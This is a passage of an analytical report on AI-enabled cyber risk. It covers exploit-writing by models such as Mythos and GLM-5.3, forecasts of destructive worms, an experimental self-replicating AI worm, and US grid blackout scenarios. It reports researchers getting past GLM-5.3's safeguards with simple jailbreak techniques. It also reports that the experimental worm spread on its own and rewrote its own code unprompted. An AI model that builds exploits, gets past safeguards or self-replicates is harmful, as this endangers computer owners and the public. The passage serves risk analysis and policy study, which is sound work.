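
Several sceptics think that earlier models could already do much of this. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, an analysis from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (a think tank), says that researchers had used older models with the right prompts to write sophisticated exploits in hours. It adds that weaker models inside purpose-built systems have outperformed stronger ones. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that researchers can find many of the same bugs without Mythos, and that the security firm Aisle claimed better results than Mythos in several tests.

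*The AI Security Landscape*, by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that there was no sudden jump and that recent models are in line with long-term trends. As evidence, it cites a largely accurate forecast from early 2025 that the best score on a difficult programming test would rise from about 60% to 87% within roughly a year.

Anthropic concedes part of this. Xiao and colleagues write that AI has probably been able to produce N-day exploits for a while, given enough time and good supporting software, and that the change is in speed and volume. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) say that Anthropic worried most about the model's ability to combine separate pieces into a complete attack, and that this was one of the main reasons it limited the model's release.

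The N-day results support the sceptics on finding flaws and Anthropic on exploiting them. Mythos Preview triggered only three more Windows flaws than Opus 4.8 did, but it used eight of the flaws it triggered to take full control of the machine, and Opus 4.8 never managed this. The Frontier Model Forum's forecast is about programming in general, whereas results on AISI's hacking tasks did depart from the trend, though AISI doesn't know whether this is a one-off or the start of faster progress. The sceptics' point about purpose-built systems is harder to answer with these tests, because Xiao and colleagues deliberately gave every model the same simple tools and didn't measure how much of the gap a weaker model could close with better ones.

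### How far behind open-weight models are

Anthropic can watch how people use its models, block requests and withdraw access. Developers of open-weight models give up most of that control because they publish the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), so anyone can download the model and run it privately. Users can often remove the safeguards too. Defenders therefore have roughly as long to prepare as open-weight models take to match the best closed ones.

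In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The leading open-weight model at the time was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. On AISI's short hacking tasks, it matched closed models released four months earlier, and on the simulation The Last Ones it matched one released nearly seven months earlier. A full attempt at the simulation cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 for the Claude models closest to it in performance.

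On 16 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released another model, Kimi K3, and planned to release the weights by 27 July. In AISI and CAISI's tests, it finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts, but it was much weaker at building exploits. Given 41 flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs websites' code, it built no exploits that could run an attacker's own code, while the most capable models built about 20.

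Z.ai narrowed this gap in August with GLM-5.3, which it released less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities, and considered it so capable at hacking that it held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen the safeguards. Even so, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic got past the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, using simple techniques that failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. They judge that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, can build complete exploits by itself.

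The research group Epoch AI then tried GLM-5.3 on the real Firefox browser in an offline environment. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) let the model read fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. The model compromised all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. In each case, loading a web page was enough for the attacker to read a file on the visitor's computer.

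These attacks had to get past Firefox's protections, which Anthropic's April test had partly left out. To break into the most recent versions, GLM-5.3 needed a second flaw that nobody had made public, which Mozilla patched on 27 October after Epoch reported it. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, although Epoch spent more than $100,000 on all the Firefox work, including building the test environment. It spent about as much on Chrome and failed to break in. Neither Z.ai nor any other company hosting the model blocked the work.

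In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry uses an Epoch index that combines several measures of hacking ability, and finds that GLM-5.3 matches the best closed models from six or seven months before its release. It was released in August, so those models date from January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. On this measure, GLM-5.3 may therefore be somewhat weaker than Anthropic's account suggests. Even so, AISI, Anthropic and Epoch all find that the gap between open-weight and closed models is months rather than years.

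### The models available in December 2026

Closed models have continued to improve. In June OpenAI made its hacking model for defenders, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more capable and less restricted, and Axios reported that it beat Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 on key benchmarks. In October Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into a larger programme that has three levels of access and that security professionals can apply to join.

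Anthropic also offers the public a model called Fable, which it suspended in June and later brought back. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, both released on 9 November, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5.2 is available to everyone and has strong restrictions on hacking and biology, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for Mythos 5.2. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch's index of general ability. The index does not measure hacking specifically, but Mythos Preview's hacking skill came from improvements in general ability.

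Measurements also show rapid progress in software work. The non-profit evaluator METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. This was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found in November 2026 that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

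The doubling time is more reliable than the number of hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by no more than 10%. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the 27-hour figure were off by that much, the true value could be as low as about 12 hours or as high as about 62.

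If hacking ability grows at the pace METR measured, a model six months behind the best can handle tasks about a third as long. AISI does not know whether open-weight models will stay about six months behind closed ones. If they do, an open-weight model about as good at hacking as Mythos 5.2 would appear around May 2027, and its developer could not limit who used it.

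## AI-built worms and a forecast of their cost

An open-weight model that wrote exploits as well as Mythos does would be available to people who are willing to release a destructive worm but cannot build one today. Halstead and Righetti tried to estimate, in dollars, how much damage such a model would add. They published their report in July 2026 but surveyed experts and forecasters before Anthropic announced Mythos. Their forecast depends on the claim that most would-be attackers are held back by the lack of an elite exploit.

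### Why elite exploits are scarce

High prices suggest that these exploits are hard to build. Brokers who resell exploits, mostly to governments, offer $1 million to $7 million for an elite one. Companies that sell spyware to intelligence agencies charge $100,000 to $800,000 for each phone a customer infects, and they sell the same tool to many customers. Apple pays researchers up to $1 million for reporting a way to take over a single recent device without its owner doing anything. Halstead and Righetti estimate from prices like these that EternalBlue would be worth around $10 million today.

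Exploit prices suggest that most of the tens of thousands of individual professional hackers at level OC2 cannot build elite exploits. If they could, many would sell them and the price would collapse. The top price at one broker, Crowdfense, rose from $3 million in 2019 to at least $7 million. Part of the rise may reflect demand, because a good exploit now gives access to more money, but demand alone probably wouldn't keep prices this high if so many hackers could supply exploits.

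An exploit's price is only an upper limit on what it cost to develop. Halstead and Righetti put the development cost at $100,000 to $1 million, mostly for skilled labour, while an OC2 hacker has at most $10,000 and several weeks. Offering money doesn't always produce an exploit. In 2016 Google offered a first prize of $200,000 for taking over Android phones using only the owner's phone number and email address, but received no viable entries in six months.

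Evidence from real attacks also suggests that lone hackers can't build elite exploits. Halstead and Righetti used an AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, to review 287 zero-days that attackers are known to have used since 2020. They found four elite exploits from 2020 to 2024 and five from 2025. Governments and spyware companies were behind nearly all of them. One, against Microsoft's Exchange servers, used flaws that the prize-winning researcher Orange Tsai and his team had found. None came from a hobbyist or a lone criminal. The analysis is preliminary and leaves out exploits that nobody has detected, but people would probably have noticed a lone attacker who used an elite exploit to cause destruction.

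Worms used to be much easier to make. ILOVEYOU, an email worm that infected about 50 million computers in 2000, took roughly two weeks of one person's time, according to an academic estimate. Halstead and Righetti guess that WannaCry took between 3 and 25 months of one person's time, not counting the exploit. They point out that the only two major worms since 2009 both relied on the NSA leak. This fits the idea that worm makers had lacked a suitable exploit, but a single leak is only one piece of evidence.

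A destructive worm might not need an elite exploit. Reviewers of the report suggested that an attacker could combine several weaker exploits, infect the computers of people who visit a popular website, or use a worm that rewrites itself to get past defences. Halstead and Righetti left all three out of their forecast, although they accept that AI might enable some of them sooner than it enables elite exploits.

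### Who is able and who is willing

Halstead and Righetti made their own estimates for each class of attacker and also ran a small survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. They invited 33 people and paid them an average of about $700 each. Some were cybersecurity experts, and the others were superforecasters, people who had scored highly in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Eight experts and 13 superforecasters replied to the first wave, in July and August 2025. Only four experts and 13 superforecasters replied to the second, in December 2025 and January 2026.

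The table gives median estimates from the second wave. It separates the ability to build an elite exploit from the ability to build the rest of the worm when someone else supplies the exploit. The last column gives the chance that at least one attacker in the class would release a worm within a year if able to. Each cell lists the estimate of Halstead and Righetti, then that of the experts, then that of the superforecasters.

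| Attacker | Can build an elite exploit | Can build the rest of the worm | Would release it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: hobbyist | 0%, 0%, 0% | 1%, 0%, 1% | 99%, 90%, 99% |
| OC2: individual professional | 0.1%, 0%, 0.5% | 8%, 0%, 7% | 85%, 85%, 99% |
| OC3: criminal or terrorist group | 6%, 1%, 25% | 33%, 5%, 50% | 4%, 60%, 90% |
| OC4: North Korea, Iran | 33%, 27%, 70% | 100%, 55%, 95% | 4%, 57%, 18% |
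| OC5: United States, China, Russia | 95%, 94%, 95% | 100%, 98%, 99% | 3%, 35%, 5% |

All three groups expect some individual to be willing to release a destructive worm, because there are so many people. Halstead and Righetti count between four and nine destructive worms that individuals made from 1998 to 2005. The maker of one worm, ILOVEYOU, apparently just wanted to prove his skill.

Criminal groups have more to lose from a major attack. In 2008 a Ukrainian group infected about 10 million computers with the Conficker worm, but never used them for a major attack because the worm had drawn too much attention. Russia rarely prosecutes hackers, yet it arrested the DarkSide group after its attack on the Colonial Pipeline caused a diplomatic incident with the United States. Collecting ransoms from thousands of small victims also takes more work than collecting them from a few rich ones. No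 terrorist group is known to have released a major worm, though terrorists might not care about prosecution. The evidence doesn't settle the matter, and the estimates for this class range from 4% to 90%.

States have to consider the damage a worm could do to them and their allies. NotPetya hit Russian companies, and Russia has not released a destructive worm since. North Korea is less exposed because it has few computers on the internet, but it earns far more from targeted theft than it did from WannaCry. It recently stole up to $1.5 billion from a single cryptocurrency exchange.

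### Where extra help would matter most

Multiplying across a row gives the yearly chance of a worm from that class. Halstead and Righetti's figures give about 2.9% for the leading states (95% × 100% × 3%). AI could at most raise these states' ability to build exploits from 95% to 100%, which would add 0.15 percentage points to the yearly chance. If AI helped only these states and the defenders, the risk might fall, because defenders would fix more flaws and the states would still have little reason to release a worm.

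For individual professionals, the same calculation gives less than 0.01%. If AI let 25% of them build elite exploits, the case the survey asked about, their yearly chance would rise to 1.7% (25% × 8% × 85%). If AI also helped with the rest of the worm, so that everyone with an exploit could complete one, the chance would rise to 21%. Giving many people with little restraint this exploit-writing ability therefore adds far more risk than giving it to states that already have it.

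States such as North Korea are an exception. If AI raised their ability to build elite exploits from 33% to 100%, the chance of a worm from this class would rise by 2.7 percentage points, compared with 1.7 points for individuals if AI helped them only with exploits. So the argument that individuals are the main danger depends on AI helping them with the whole worm. Halstead and Righetti think it probably would, because writing exploits and writing worms both depend on general coding ability. Without that help, a finished exploit might be of little use to individuals, since the median expert put an individual professional's chance of building the rest of the worm at zero.

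These calculations are rough, partly because the model treats everyone in a class as equally capable. An 85% chance that at least one professional is willing implies an average of about two willing people a year, and only one of them has to succeed. If willing people are as likely as anyone else to be capable, the 1.7% rises to about 4%. Halstead and Righetti acknowledge that estimating the number of attackers separately might have been better.

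With no further progress in AI, the yearly chance of a destructive worm across all five classes is about 4% using the authors' medians, 26% using the superforecasters' and 38% using the experts'. The historical rate since 2009 is about 13%. Most of the experts' figure comes from the United States, China and Russia, which four experts rated as much more willing than the authors did.

Halstead and Righetti used their own range for the cost of a worm, with the $150 billion ceiling taken from the worst-case versions of the 2017 worms. They ran the model many times with values drawn from the ranges of uncertainty, and estimated that AI of the kind described would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major worm.

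### The chance of a $10 billion worm

In the first wave, respondents also estimated the risk directly, without the separate steps. They compared two scenarios. In the first, AI made no further progress. In the second, a study at the end of 2025 found that AI let 25% of OC2 hackers find a flaw and build an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. Respondents assumed that the AI had open weights and no safeguards.

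| Median estimate for 2026 | No further AI progress | With the AI described |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage: experts | about 12% | 41% |
| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage: superforecasters | about 5% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all destructive worms: experts | $15 billion | $67 billion |
| Expected damage from all destructive worms: superforecasters | $10 billion | $33 billion |

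The last column is conditional, so 41% was not the experts' forecast for 2026 as it actually turned out. Respondents attributed the increase mainly to the large number of OC2 hackers and their lack of restraint. Some added that less skilled attackers are more likely to do enormous damage by accident, because they aim their attacks poorly.

This is weak evidence for precise numbers. Halstead and Righetti chose experts who were easy to reach, some of whom had already commented on drafts of the report. Respondents could not discuss their answers with one another. Nobody can score forecasts about a situation that never arises.

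All the respondents received a 16-page version of the report, without the authors' estimates, before answering. The full report argues that elite exploits are the main obstacle. If the short version did too, the respondents' agreement is weaker support than it looks. The authors also moved their estimates of the abilities of criminal groups and less capable states towards the respondents' answers, so agreement on those figures is not independent.

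### Why the dollar totals look too high

Halstead and Righetti do not believe the $15 billion and $10 billion figures in the middle column. WannaCry and NotPetya together cost around $11 billion, or less than $1 billion a year since 2009. Smaller worms probably don't make up the difference. Worms spread exponentially, so the few largest, which are already counted, should account for most of the damage.

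The respondents' answers also conflict with each other. If a worm that causes more than $10 billion in damage causes at most $100 billion, the experts' estimates of the probability of such a worm imply expected damage of $2.4 billion a year, and the superforecasters' estimates imply about $1 billion a year. These figures are much closer to the historical record.

Estimates for very unlikely disasters may explain part of the gap. Both groups gave a chance of about 0.1% that worms would do between $1 trillion and $10 trillion in damage in 2026, even without further progress in AI. That adds between $1 billion and $10 billion to expected damage. A respondent who would have been equally happy with 0.01% could have changed the total by billions of dollars by writing that instead. Even $1 trillion is nearly seven times the $150 billion ceiling, so anyone who accepts the ceiling should discount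 these totals heavily.

The increase is more believable than the totals, because a baseline that is too high inflates both columns. The AI described roughly triples the chance of a $10 billion worm and multiplies expected damage by 3.3 to 4.5. A three- to fivefold increase on the historical average of about $1 billion a year would add $2 billion to $4 billion. That is well within the model's range of $1 billion to $10 billion, though the two methods share many respondents.

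### When AI might reach this level

Respondents in the first wave also forecast when AI would be able to give 25% of OC2 hackers this ability. The median forecasts were 2031 for experts and 2029 for superforecasters according to the report's summary, but 2032 and 2030 according to its main text. Halstead and Righetti now consider both sets of dates conservative. When the respondents answered, AI models were good at finding flaws but poor at exploiting them, and within months Mythos was good at both.

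In July 2026 Halstead and Righetti still thought that AI had not reached the level in their scenario. Nobody had released a version of Mythos without strong safeguards, and none of the exploits it was known to have written fully met their definition of elite. But they found it hard to rule out that an open-weight model as good as Mythos would be enough.

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 the following month, and Anthropic judged that it could build complete exploits by itself. This makes the forecast of 2029 seem late. But AI may not have reached the forecast level yet, because the scenario is about what moderately skilled people can do with a model in three months, and Anthropic and Epoch tested what GLM-5.3 could do when their own researchers ran it.

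### The wait for users to install patches

Better AI helps defenders as well as attackers, since both can use the same models. Halstead and Righetti argue that the balance between them changes over time. AI helps both sides find flaws faster, and it helps attackers write exploits and defenders write patches faster. But it speeds up the installation of patches much less, since that depends on millions of separate owners.

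Even if a software maker uses AI to find a flaw and writes a patch in a day, an attacker's AI can study the published patch and produce an exploit within hours, when hardly anyone has installed the update. When exploits took weeks to write, many owners had updated by the time one was ready. If owners patched at the same pace as they patched Microsoft Exchange servers in 2021, an attacker with an exploit on the first day could reach about five times as many servers as one who needed ten days, and more than twelve times as many as one who needed 23.

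The length of the dangerous period depends on how quickly people update their software. Between 2008 and 2014, it took about 100 days for half of users to install a typical patch. Halstead and Righetti lack good recent data, but think it now takes two weeks to three months for 90% of users of common software to install one. They expect a new model with better hacking skills to raise the risk of worms for about that long, unless governments or companies find ways to get patches installed faster.

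Defenders benefit more slowly, through new software releases. Developers can use AI to find and fix flaws in a program before releasing it, before attackers can exploit them. Apple and Google release a new operating system about once a year, while Microsoft releases a major update every year and a new version of Windows about every three years. Halstead and Righetti therefore expect defenders to start benefiting 6 to 12 months after the AI tools appear.

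After that, the effect is uncertain. It depends on how much new software people write, whether AI keeps finding flaws in programs already in use, and whether attackers and defenders find the same flaws. If they do, each patch removes a flaw that an attacker might have been saving. Automation could make both sides more likely to find the same flaws, but different models and prompts could lead them to different ones.

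The argument is simplest for a single new model, but developers release stronger ones every few months. If each one finds flaws that earlier models missed, a new dangerous period could begin before defenders have gained much from the last model. The increase in risk, which would be temporary with one model, could then last for years.

### Safeguards and a four-month head start

The survey asked how two policies would change the chance of a $10 billion worm, compared with releasing the model's weights without safeguards. Under one policy, companies keep the model closed, train it to refuse requests for exploits, and fix jailbreaks (ways of getting around the refusals). Under the other, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Google and three vetted organisations of professional bug hunters get an unrestricted version for four months, while everyone else gets a version with safeguards. The developer then releases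 the weights.

The median expert and the median superforecaster thought both policies would reduce the risk. Respondents disagreed widely about how much, and some expected little effect.

Respondents thought safeguards would work best against hobbyists and individual professionals. More capable attackers could get past the safeguards, or steal the model's weights and sell elite exploits as a service, which would also help less skilled attackers. Respondents also thought companies would struggle to tell criminals from legitimate security researchers.

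Many doubted that four months would be long enough, because defenders have a lot of software to protect and might find more flaws than they could fix. Some also argued that releasing the weights afterwards would cancel much of the benefit, since attackers could keep using the model indefinitely.

The policy of keeping models closed assumed that open-weight models would stay about as good as the best ones of August 2024, but GLM-5.3 is far better. If closed models are only months ahead, their safeguards mostly delay misuse. Project Glasswing resembled the head-start policy, although Anthropic never planned to release the weights of Mythos. Its members had just over four months before GLM-5.3 came out, and the flaws they found remain dangerous until users install the patches.

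### Worms that adapt as they spread

Halstead and Righetti's forecast covers worms that cannot change their own code after release. Such a worm carries a fixed set of exploits, so it stops spreading once everyone has patched the flaws they use. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) describes an experimental worm that uses an AI model to work out a different attack for each computer it targets.

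They tested it on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, a mix of Linux and Windows computers and simulated smart devices. The researchers had given each machine at least one known flaw or common security mistake. The worm started on one machine with no information about the others and ran for seven days without human help. The researchers repeated this 15 times.

On average, the worm gained administrator-level control of 23.1 of the 33 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 62%. Some copies were seven generations removed from the original. The worm also read published security advisories and used them to exploit three flaws that became public only after its AI model had finished training.

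The worm used an ordinary open-weight AI model from 2025, small enough to run on a single data-centre graphics processor. When the worm took over a machine with a suitable processor, it installed another copy of the model, which copies of the worm on weaker machines could also use. The attacker therefore pays nothing extra for each new infection, and no AI company can stop the worm by closing an account. Removing one infected machine doesn't stop it either, because the surviving copies can use other machines.

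A smaller experiment also suggests that such a worm doesn't need one of the best AI models. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B copied itself across four virtual machines on three continents, using a different vulnerability each time.

The adaptive worm got in through many ordinary weaknesses rather than one elite exploit, so, unlike WannaCry, it is not limited to computers that share a single flaw. This matters for Halstead and Righetti's forecast because a forecast that starts from the scarcity of elite exploits could leave out this kind of attack altogether.

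But the laboratory network was much easier to attack than a real one. Every machine was vulnerable, whereas a company's weak machines would be scattered among well-protected ones. No security software or staff tried to stop the worm. Guan and colleagues also deliberately gave it no means of hiding, so little can be learned from the results about whether such a worm could avoid detection. The researchers measured how far the worm spread, not what an outbreak would cost.

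The worm was also slow. It spread from one machine to about 21 in a week, so infections doubled every day and a half on average, compared with every 1.2 hours for WannaCry in its early stages. The comparison exaggerates the difference a little, because the worm was running out of new machines on such a small network. Still, a worm that takes days to spread gives defenders time to respond, which they did not have with WannaCry in 2017.

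Guan and colleagues left technical details out of their paper and told the Canadian government about the threat before publishing. They also placed the barriers that contained the experiment outside the virtual machines, where the worm could not reach them. This was a sensible precaution, because the worm sometimes rewrote its own code after a failed attack, although nobody had instructed it to.

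Ordinary defences should still work against an adaptive worm. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which reviews the experiment, lists ways to cut off the worm's routes: dividing networks into segments, cancelling stolen passwords, isolating infected machines and installing patches. Defenders would have to address many weaknesses at once, though, because a single patch would close only one route.

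## A week-long blackout of the US power grid

An attack on the computers that control a power grid can do much more harm per computer than a worm, because a blackout also disrupts homes, hospitals and factories that the attacker never hacked. In a July 2026 GovAI report, Matthew van der Merwe estimates that an AI-enabled attack on the US grid would have to cut power to around 100 million people for roughly a week to cause $100 billion in damage. He also examines whether this scenario should guide AI companies' safeguards.

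### Checking the $100 billion

A week without power for 100 million people is 700 million person-days, so the estimate implies a loss of about $143 per person per day. The US economy produces around $240 per person per day. Losing 60% of that is plausible, since some firms have generators and others catch up on the work later.

In 2003, the largest blackout in US history cut power to about 50 million people in the northeastern United States and Canada. *Cyberattacks on Energy Infrastructures* (2022) reports that it lasted two days and cost the US economy about $6 billion. Johansmeyer's *Lights Out* (2025) reports that it lasted at least 29 hours and cost less than $10 billion.

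The security firm Dragos and the consultancy Brattle Group expect a smaller attack that blacks out 100,000 customers to cost nearly $39 million a day, according to Energy Central's *Grid-scale battery energy storage systems face heightened risk of cyberattack*. A customer is one electricity meter, which serves about two people on average. In London, attacks could cut off 1.5 million people or more and cost about £111 million a day, according to research by Edward Oughton reported in UK Construction Media.

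The most detailed estimate comes from *Business Blackout*, a 2015 study by Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge. In the mildest version of its scenario, 93 million people lose power for an average of 3.78 days.

| Blackout | Source | Cost per person per day |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million Americans for a week | GovAI | $143 |
| Northeast blackout, 2003 | *Cyberattacks on Energy Infrastructures*, Johansmeyer | $60 to $166 (roughly $110 to $300 at today's prices) |
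| 100,000 US customers | Energy Central | about $190 |
| London | UK Construction Media | at most £74 (about $100) |
| US Northeast, direct losses only | Lloyd's and Cambridge | $173 |
| US Northeast, all losses over five years | Lloyd's and Cambridge | $691 |

Van der Merwe's figure fits well with every row except the last, which includes indirect losses such as broken supply chains, lost investment and businesses that move away. Lloyd's and Cambridge estimated these losses with an economic model in which confidence falls by 5% to 20% and the economy takes more than two years to recover fully. At their rate, a week without power for 100 million people would cost around $500 billion.

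The worst Lloyd's blackout costs ten times as much as van der Merwe's, although both affect similar numbers of people. It costs more because it lasts about twice as long and the Lloyd's total includes five years of indirect losses.

Johansmeyer objects that in the Lloyd's study, less than twice as many people lose power as in the 2003 blackout, but the damage is more than 24 times as large. He doesn't account for how long the power is out. The mildest Lloyd's blackout is nearly six times as large as the 2003 one in person-days without power, so scaling up the 2003 cost of up to $10 billion gives up to $58 billion, close to the study's $61 billion in direct losses. His objection is therefore a reason to doubt the study's indirect losses, which nobody has observed after a real blackout of this kind, but not its direct losses.

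### The attacks on Ukraine's grid

Real attacks on power grids have been far smaller. In December 2015, Russian hackers cut off power to about 230,000 people in Ukraine for one to six hours. That is at most 57,500 person-days without power, and 700 million person-days is about 12,000 times as many. Van der Merwe likewise estimates that his scenario is four orders of magnitude larger than any recorded cyberattack on a grid.

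Russia later attempted two attacks that would have been worse. In 2016 its hackers blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. *Electric Grid Cyberattack* (Tomes, 2024) reports that they also tried to disable safety equipment so that restoring the power would cause physical damage, but mistakes in their software prevented this. In April 2022, during the full-scale invasion, they prepared an attack that could have cut off power to 2 million people, using software meant to slow repairs, but it failed. Even if it had worked and lasted a full day, van der Merwe's scenario would still be 350 times as large.

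That November, Russian missiles and bombs left 4.5 million Ukrainians without power. Johansmeyer concludes that conventional weapons succeeded where hacking had failed. He also searched the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) database of 873 state cyber operations from 2005 to 2023 and found only eight that sabotaged energy infrastructure or destroyed its data.

As of March 2026, the United States had avoided a large-scale breach of its grid, according to *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (McDonnell, 2026), but its rivals may not have wanted to start a war. Ukraine is better evidence of how hard it is to cause a long blackout. Russia had experienced hackers and a strong motive to use them, yet its attacks there cut power for only a few hours. In July 2026 an attack reportedly shut down one British power facility for four days, but TrendAI's *UK Power Facility Cyberattack Shutdown*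 notes that the wider supply was unaffected.

### Two ways to keep the power off

Power plants have to produce almost exactly as much electricity as people are using at every moment. When supply and demand differ too much, automatic safety equipment disconnects plants and lines to protect them. This can overload the rest of the grid, which then disconnects too. Engineers call this a cascading blackout. In 2003, one that probably began with a fault on a single power line in Ohio spread across several states.

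A blackout caused by a cascade rarely lasts a week, because most of the equipment disconnects before it is damaged. Tomes thinks operators can usually restore power within about a day. At van der Merwe's rate, one day without power for 100 million people would cost about $14 billion. To bring the cost to $100 billion, the attacker would have to stop operators from restoring power for another six days.

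Van der Merwe examines two ways to cause a week-long blackout. The first is to physically damage critical equipment. Manufacturers build large generators and transformers to order, which takes months, and utilities have few spares. But a grid has reserve capacity, so losing a few machines is not enough. The second is to trigger a cascading failure and then prolong the outage, by interfering with the recovery or by making operators afraid to reconnect their equipment.

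In a scenario from Lloyd's and Cambridge, an unidentified group hires programmers, who plant malicious software in the control rooms of power plants and leave it dormant for months. The software reaches more than 100 sites, but safety equipment defeats the attack at 57% of the control rooms. On a summer day the group damages 50 generators, and 15 states and Washington DC lose power. Half the area has electricity again within three days. Restoring the rest takes longer, mainly because the power companies don't know what destroyed the generators and don't want to risk more of them.

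| Version | Generators damaged | Time until 90% have power | Average days without power | Direct losses | Losses over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 50 | 2 weeks | 3.78 | $61 billion | $243 billion |
| S2 | 50 | 3 weeks | 8.08 | $130 billion | $544 billion |
| X1 | 100 | 4 weeks | 13.83 | $223 billion | $1,024 billion |

Tomes doubts that the blackout would last this long. Fifty generators supply only about 10% of the region's capacity, so he expects operators to restore around 90% of service within a day. He roughly estimates that attackers would have to damage about 400 generators to keep half the customers in the eastern United States without power for longer.

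His objection depends on how nervous the operators are. As an example of a cautious company, he cites Colonial Pipeline, which closed its fuel pipeline for six days in 2021 after criminals encrypted its office computers, although the attack had not reached the pipeline's controls. Grid operators would be under far more pressure to restart, because hospitals would be running on backup generators and water pumps would have stopped. It seems believable that they would hesitate for two or three days, but not for two weeks unless the attackers struck again.

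Tomes guessed in 2024 that the yearly chance of a $100 billion grid attack was between 0.1% and 1%. Lloyd's and Cambridge judged their scenario likely enough for insurers to prepare for, using the industry's benchmark of a 1-in-200-year event, or 0.5% a year. Neither figure comes from data, and the models of the grid are also weak. Carnegie Mellon University warns that many studies of grid attacks use artificial or outdated networks that don't reflect how resilient real ones are. These studies also tend to model the grid under normal operations, although weaknesses often appear when a grid is already under stress.

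### Why coordination is the limit

Causing the blackout by either route requires an attacker to combine many different abilities in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets, and few organisations have the operational capacity for that. Van der Merwe found no bottleneck comparable to the one very good exploit that a worm's author needs before the worm can copy itself.

The US grid consists of three large networks, each with thousands of utilities, according to *Iran Conflict Heightens Cyber Threats to U.S. Energy Infrastructure*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The utilities have different budgets, staff and security standards. An attacker needs people who can break into office networks, people who understand industrial control systems, and power engineers who can predict how the grid will react. They have to stay hidden in many places for months, then act in all of them at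 once.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attack needs 100 sites and that each break-in has a 95% chance of going unnoticed until the chosen day. If detection at each site is independent, the chance that all 100 break-ins go unnoticed is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. With a 99% chance per site, that rises to about 37%. Attackers can break into more sites than they need, as they do in the Lloyd's scenario, but each extra site gives defenders another chance to uncover the operation.

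Tomes points out that many utilities use the same control equipment, so an exploit that works at one may work at others, and breaking into fifty sites takes less than fifty times the effort of breaking into one. Defenders could benefit from the similarity too, if the first utility to find an intruder warned the rest. In the Lloyd's scenario, several companies notice strange traffic but keep quiet to protect their reputations. CFR thinks existing security measures would probably not stop a determined and capable attacker, and says efforts to share such warnings across the industry are in their infancy.

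### Attacks on grid batteries

Large batteries now help to balance many grids, and a recent model suggests that attackers could use them to disrupt those grids. Batteries International's *Latest analysis warns on BESS cyber security as ‘billion-dollar-blackouts’ loom* (2026) describes how the security firm Centrii simulated coordinated attacks 10,000 times. The attacks would not damage the batteries but would make them operate abnormally, and the combined effect would set off cascading failures in under two minutes.

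| | Texas | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Battery units compromised | about 1,500 (5.4% of the fleet) | about 400 (29% of capacity) |
| People without power | 30 million | 67 million |
| Damage | $12 billion to $65 billion | £2 billion to £10 billion |
| Damage per person | $400 to $2,167 | £30 to £149 |

Centrii's loss estimates for Texas are hard to explain, because an attack that damages no equipment should cause only a short blackout. At $143 per person per day, one day without power for 30 million Texans would cost about $4 billion. At that rate, Centrii's estimates imply a blackout of roughly 3 to 15 days in Texas, compared with a few hours to a day and a half in Britain. Centrii also puts the chance of a major attack on grid batteries within five years at 92%. The firm sells risk assessments to energy companies, so it has an interest in high estimates.

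Compromising 400 or 1,500 units sounds like the coordination problem that van der Merwe describes. Coordination would be much easier if a single supplier could reach many batteries remotely, because breaking into that supplier might replace hundreds of separate break-ins. NotPetya entered thousands of Ukrainian networks this way, through one accounting program. In August 2026 the US government declared a national emergency over concerns that battery storage and other power equipment could contain hidden malicious components.

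Johns Hopkins APL's *Surfing the Wave* (2025) argues instead that this trend makes blackouts harder to cause, since solar panels and batteries spread generation over many more places and an attacker has to disrupt many more targets. Both arguments can be right, because dispersed equipment makes a grid safer if its owners run it independently, and less so if it all depends on the same software.

Better protection looks cheap next to the losses from a blackout. Centrii estimates that bringing the Texas batteries up to a recognised security standard would cost $800 million to $2.8 billion. Even a one-day blackout would cost more, though whether the protection is worth its cost also depends on how likely an attack is. But power companies bear little of the loss. In the mildest scenario from Lloyd's and Cambridge, they lose $1.15 billion in electricity sales, less than 2% of the direct damage.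 Regulation also largely shields them from lawsuits by customers.

### Deaths, and what hurricanes show

Lloyd's and Cambridge describe a blackout scenario in which people die in road accidents at dark junctions, from heat in nursing homes, and in hospitals where generators fail. Water pumps stop, sewage plants overflow, and a chemical leak into the water supply leaves 10,000 people needing treatment. Lloyd's and Cambridge expect the death rate to rise but don't estimate the total number of deaths.

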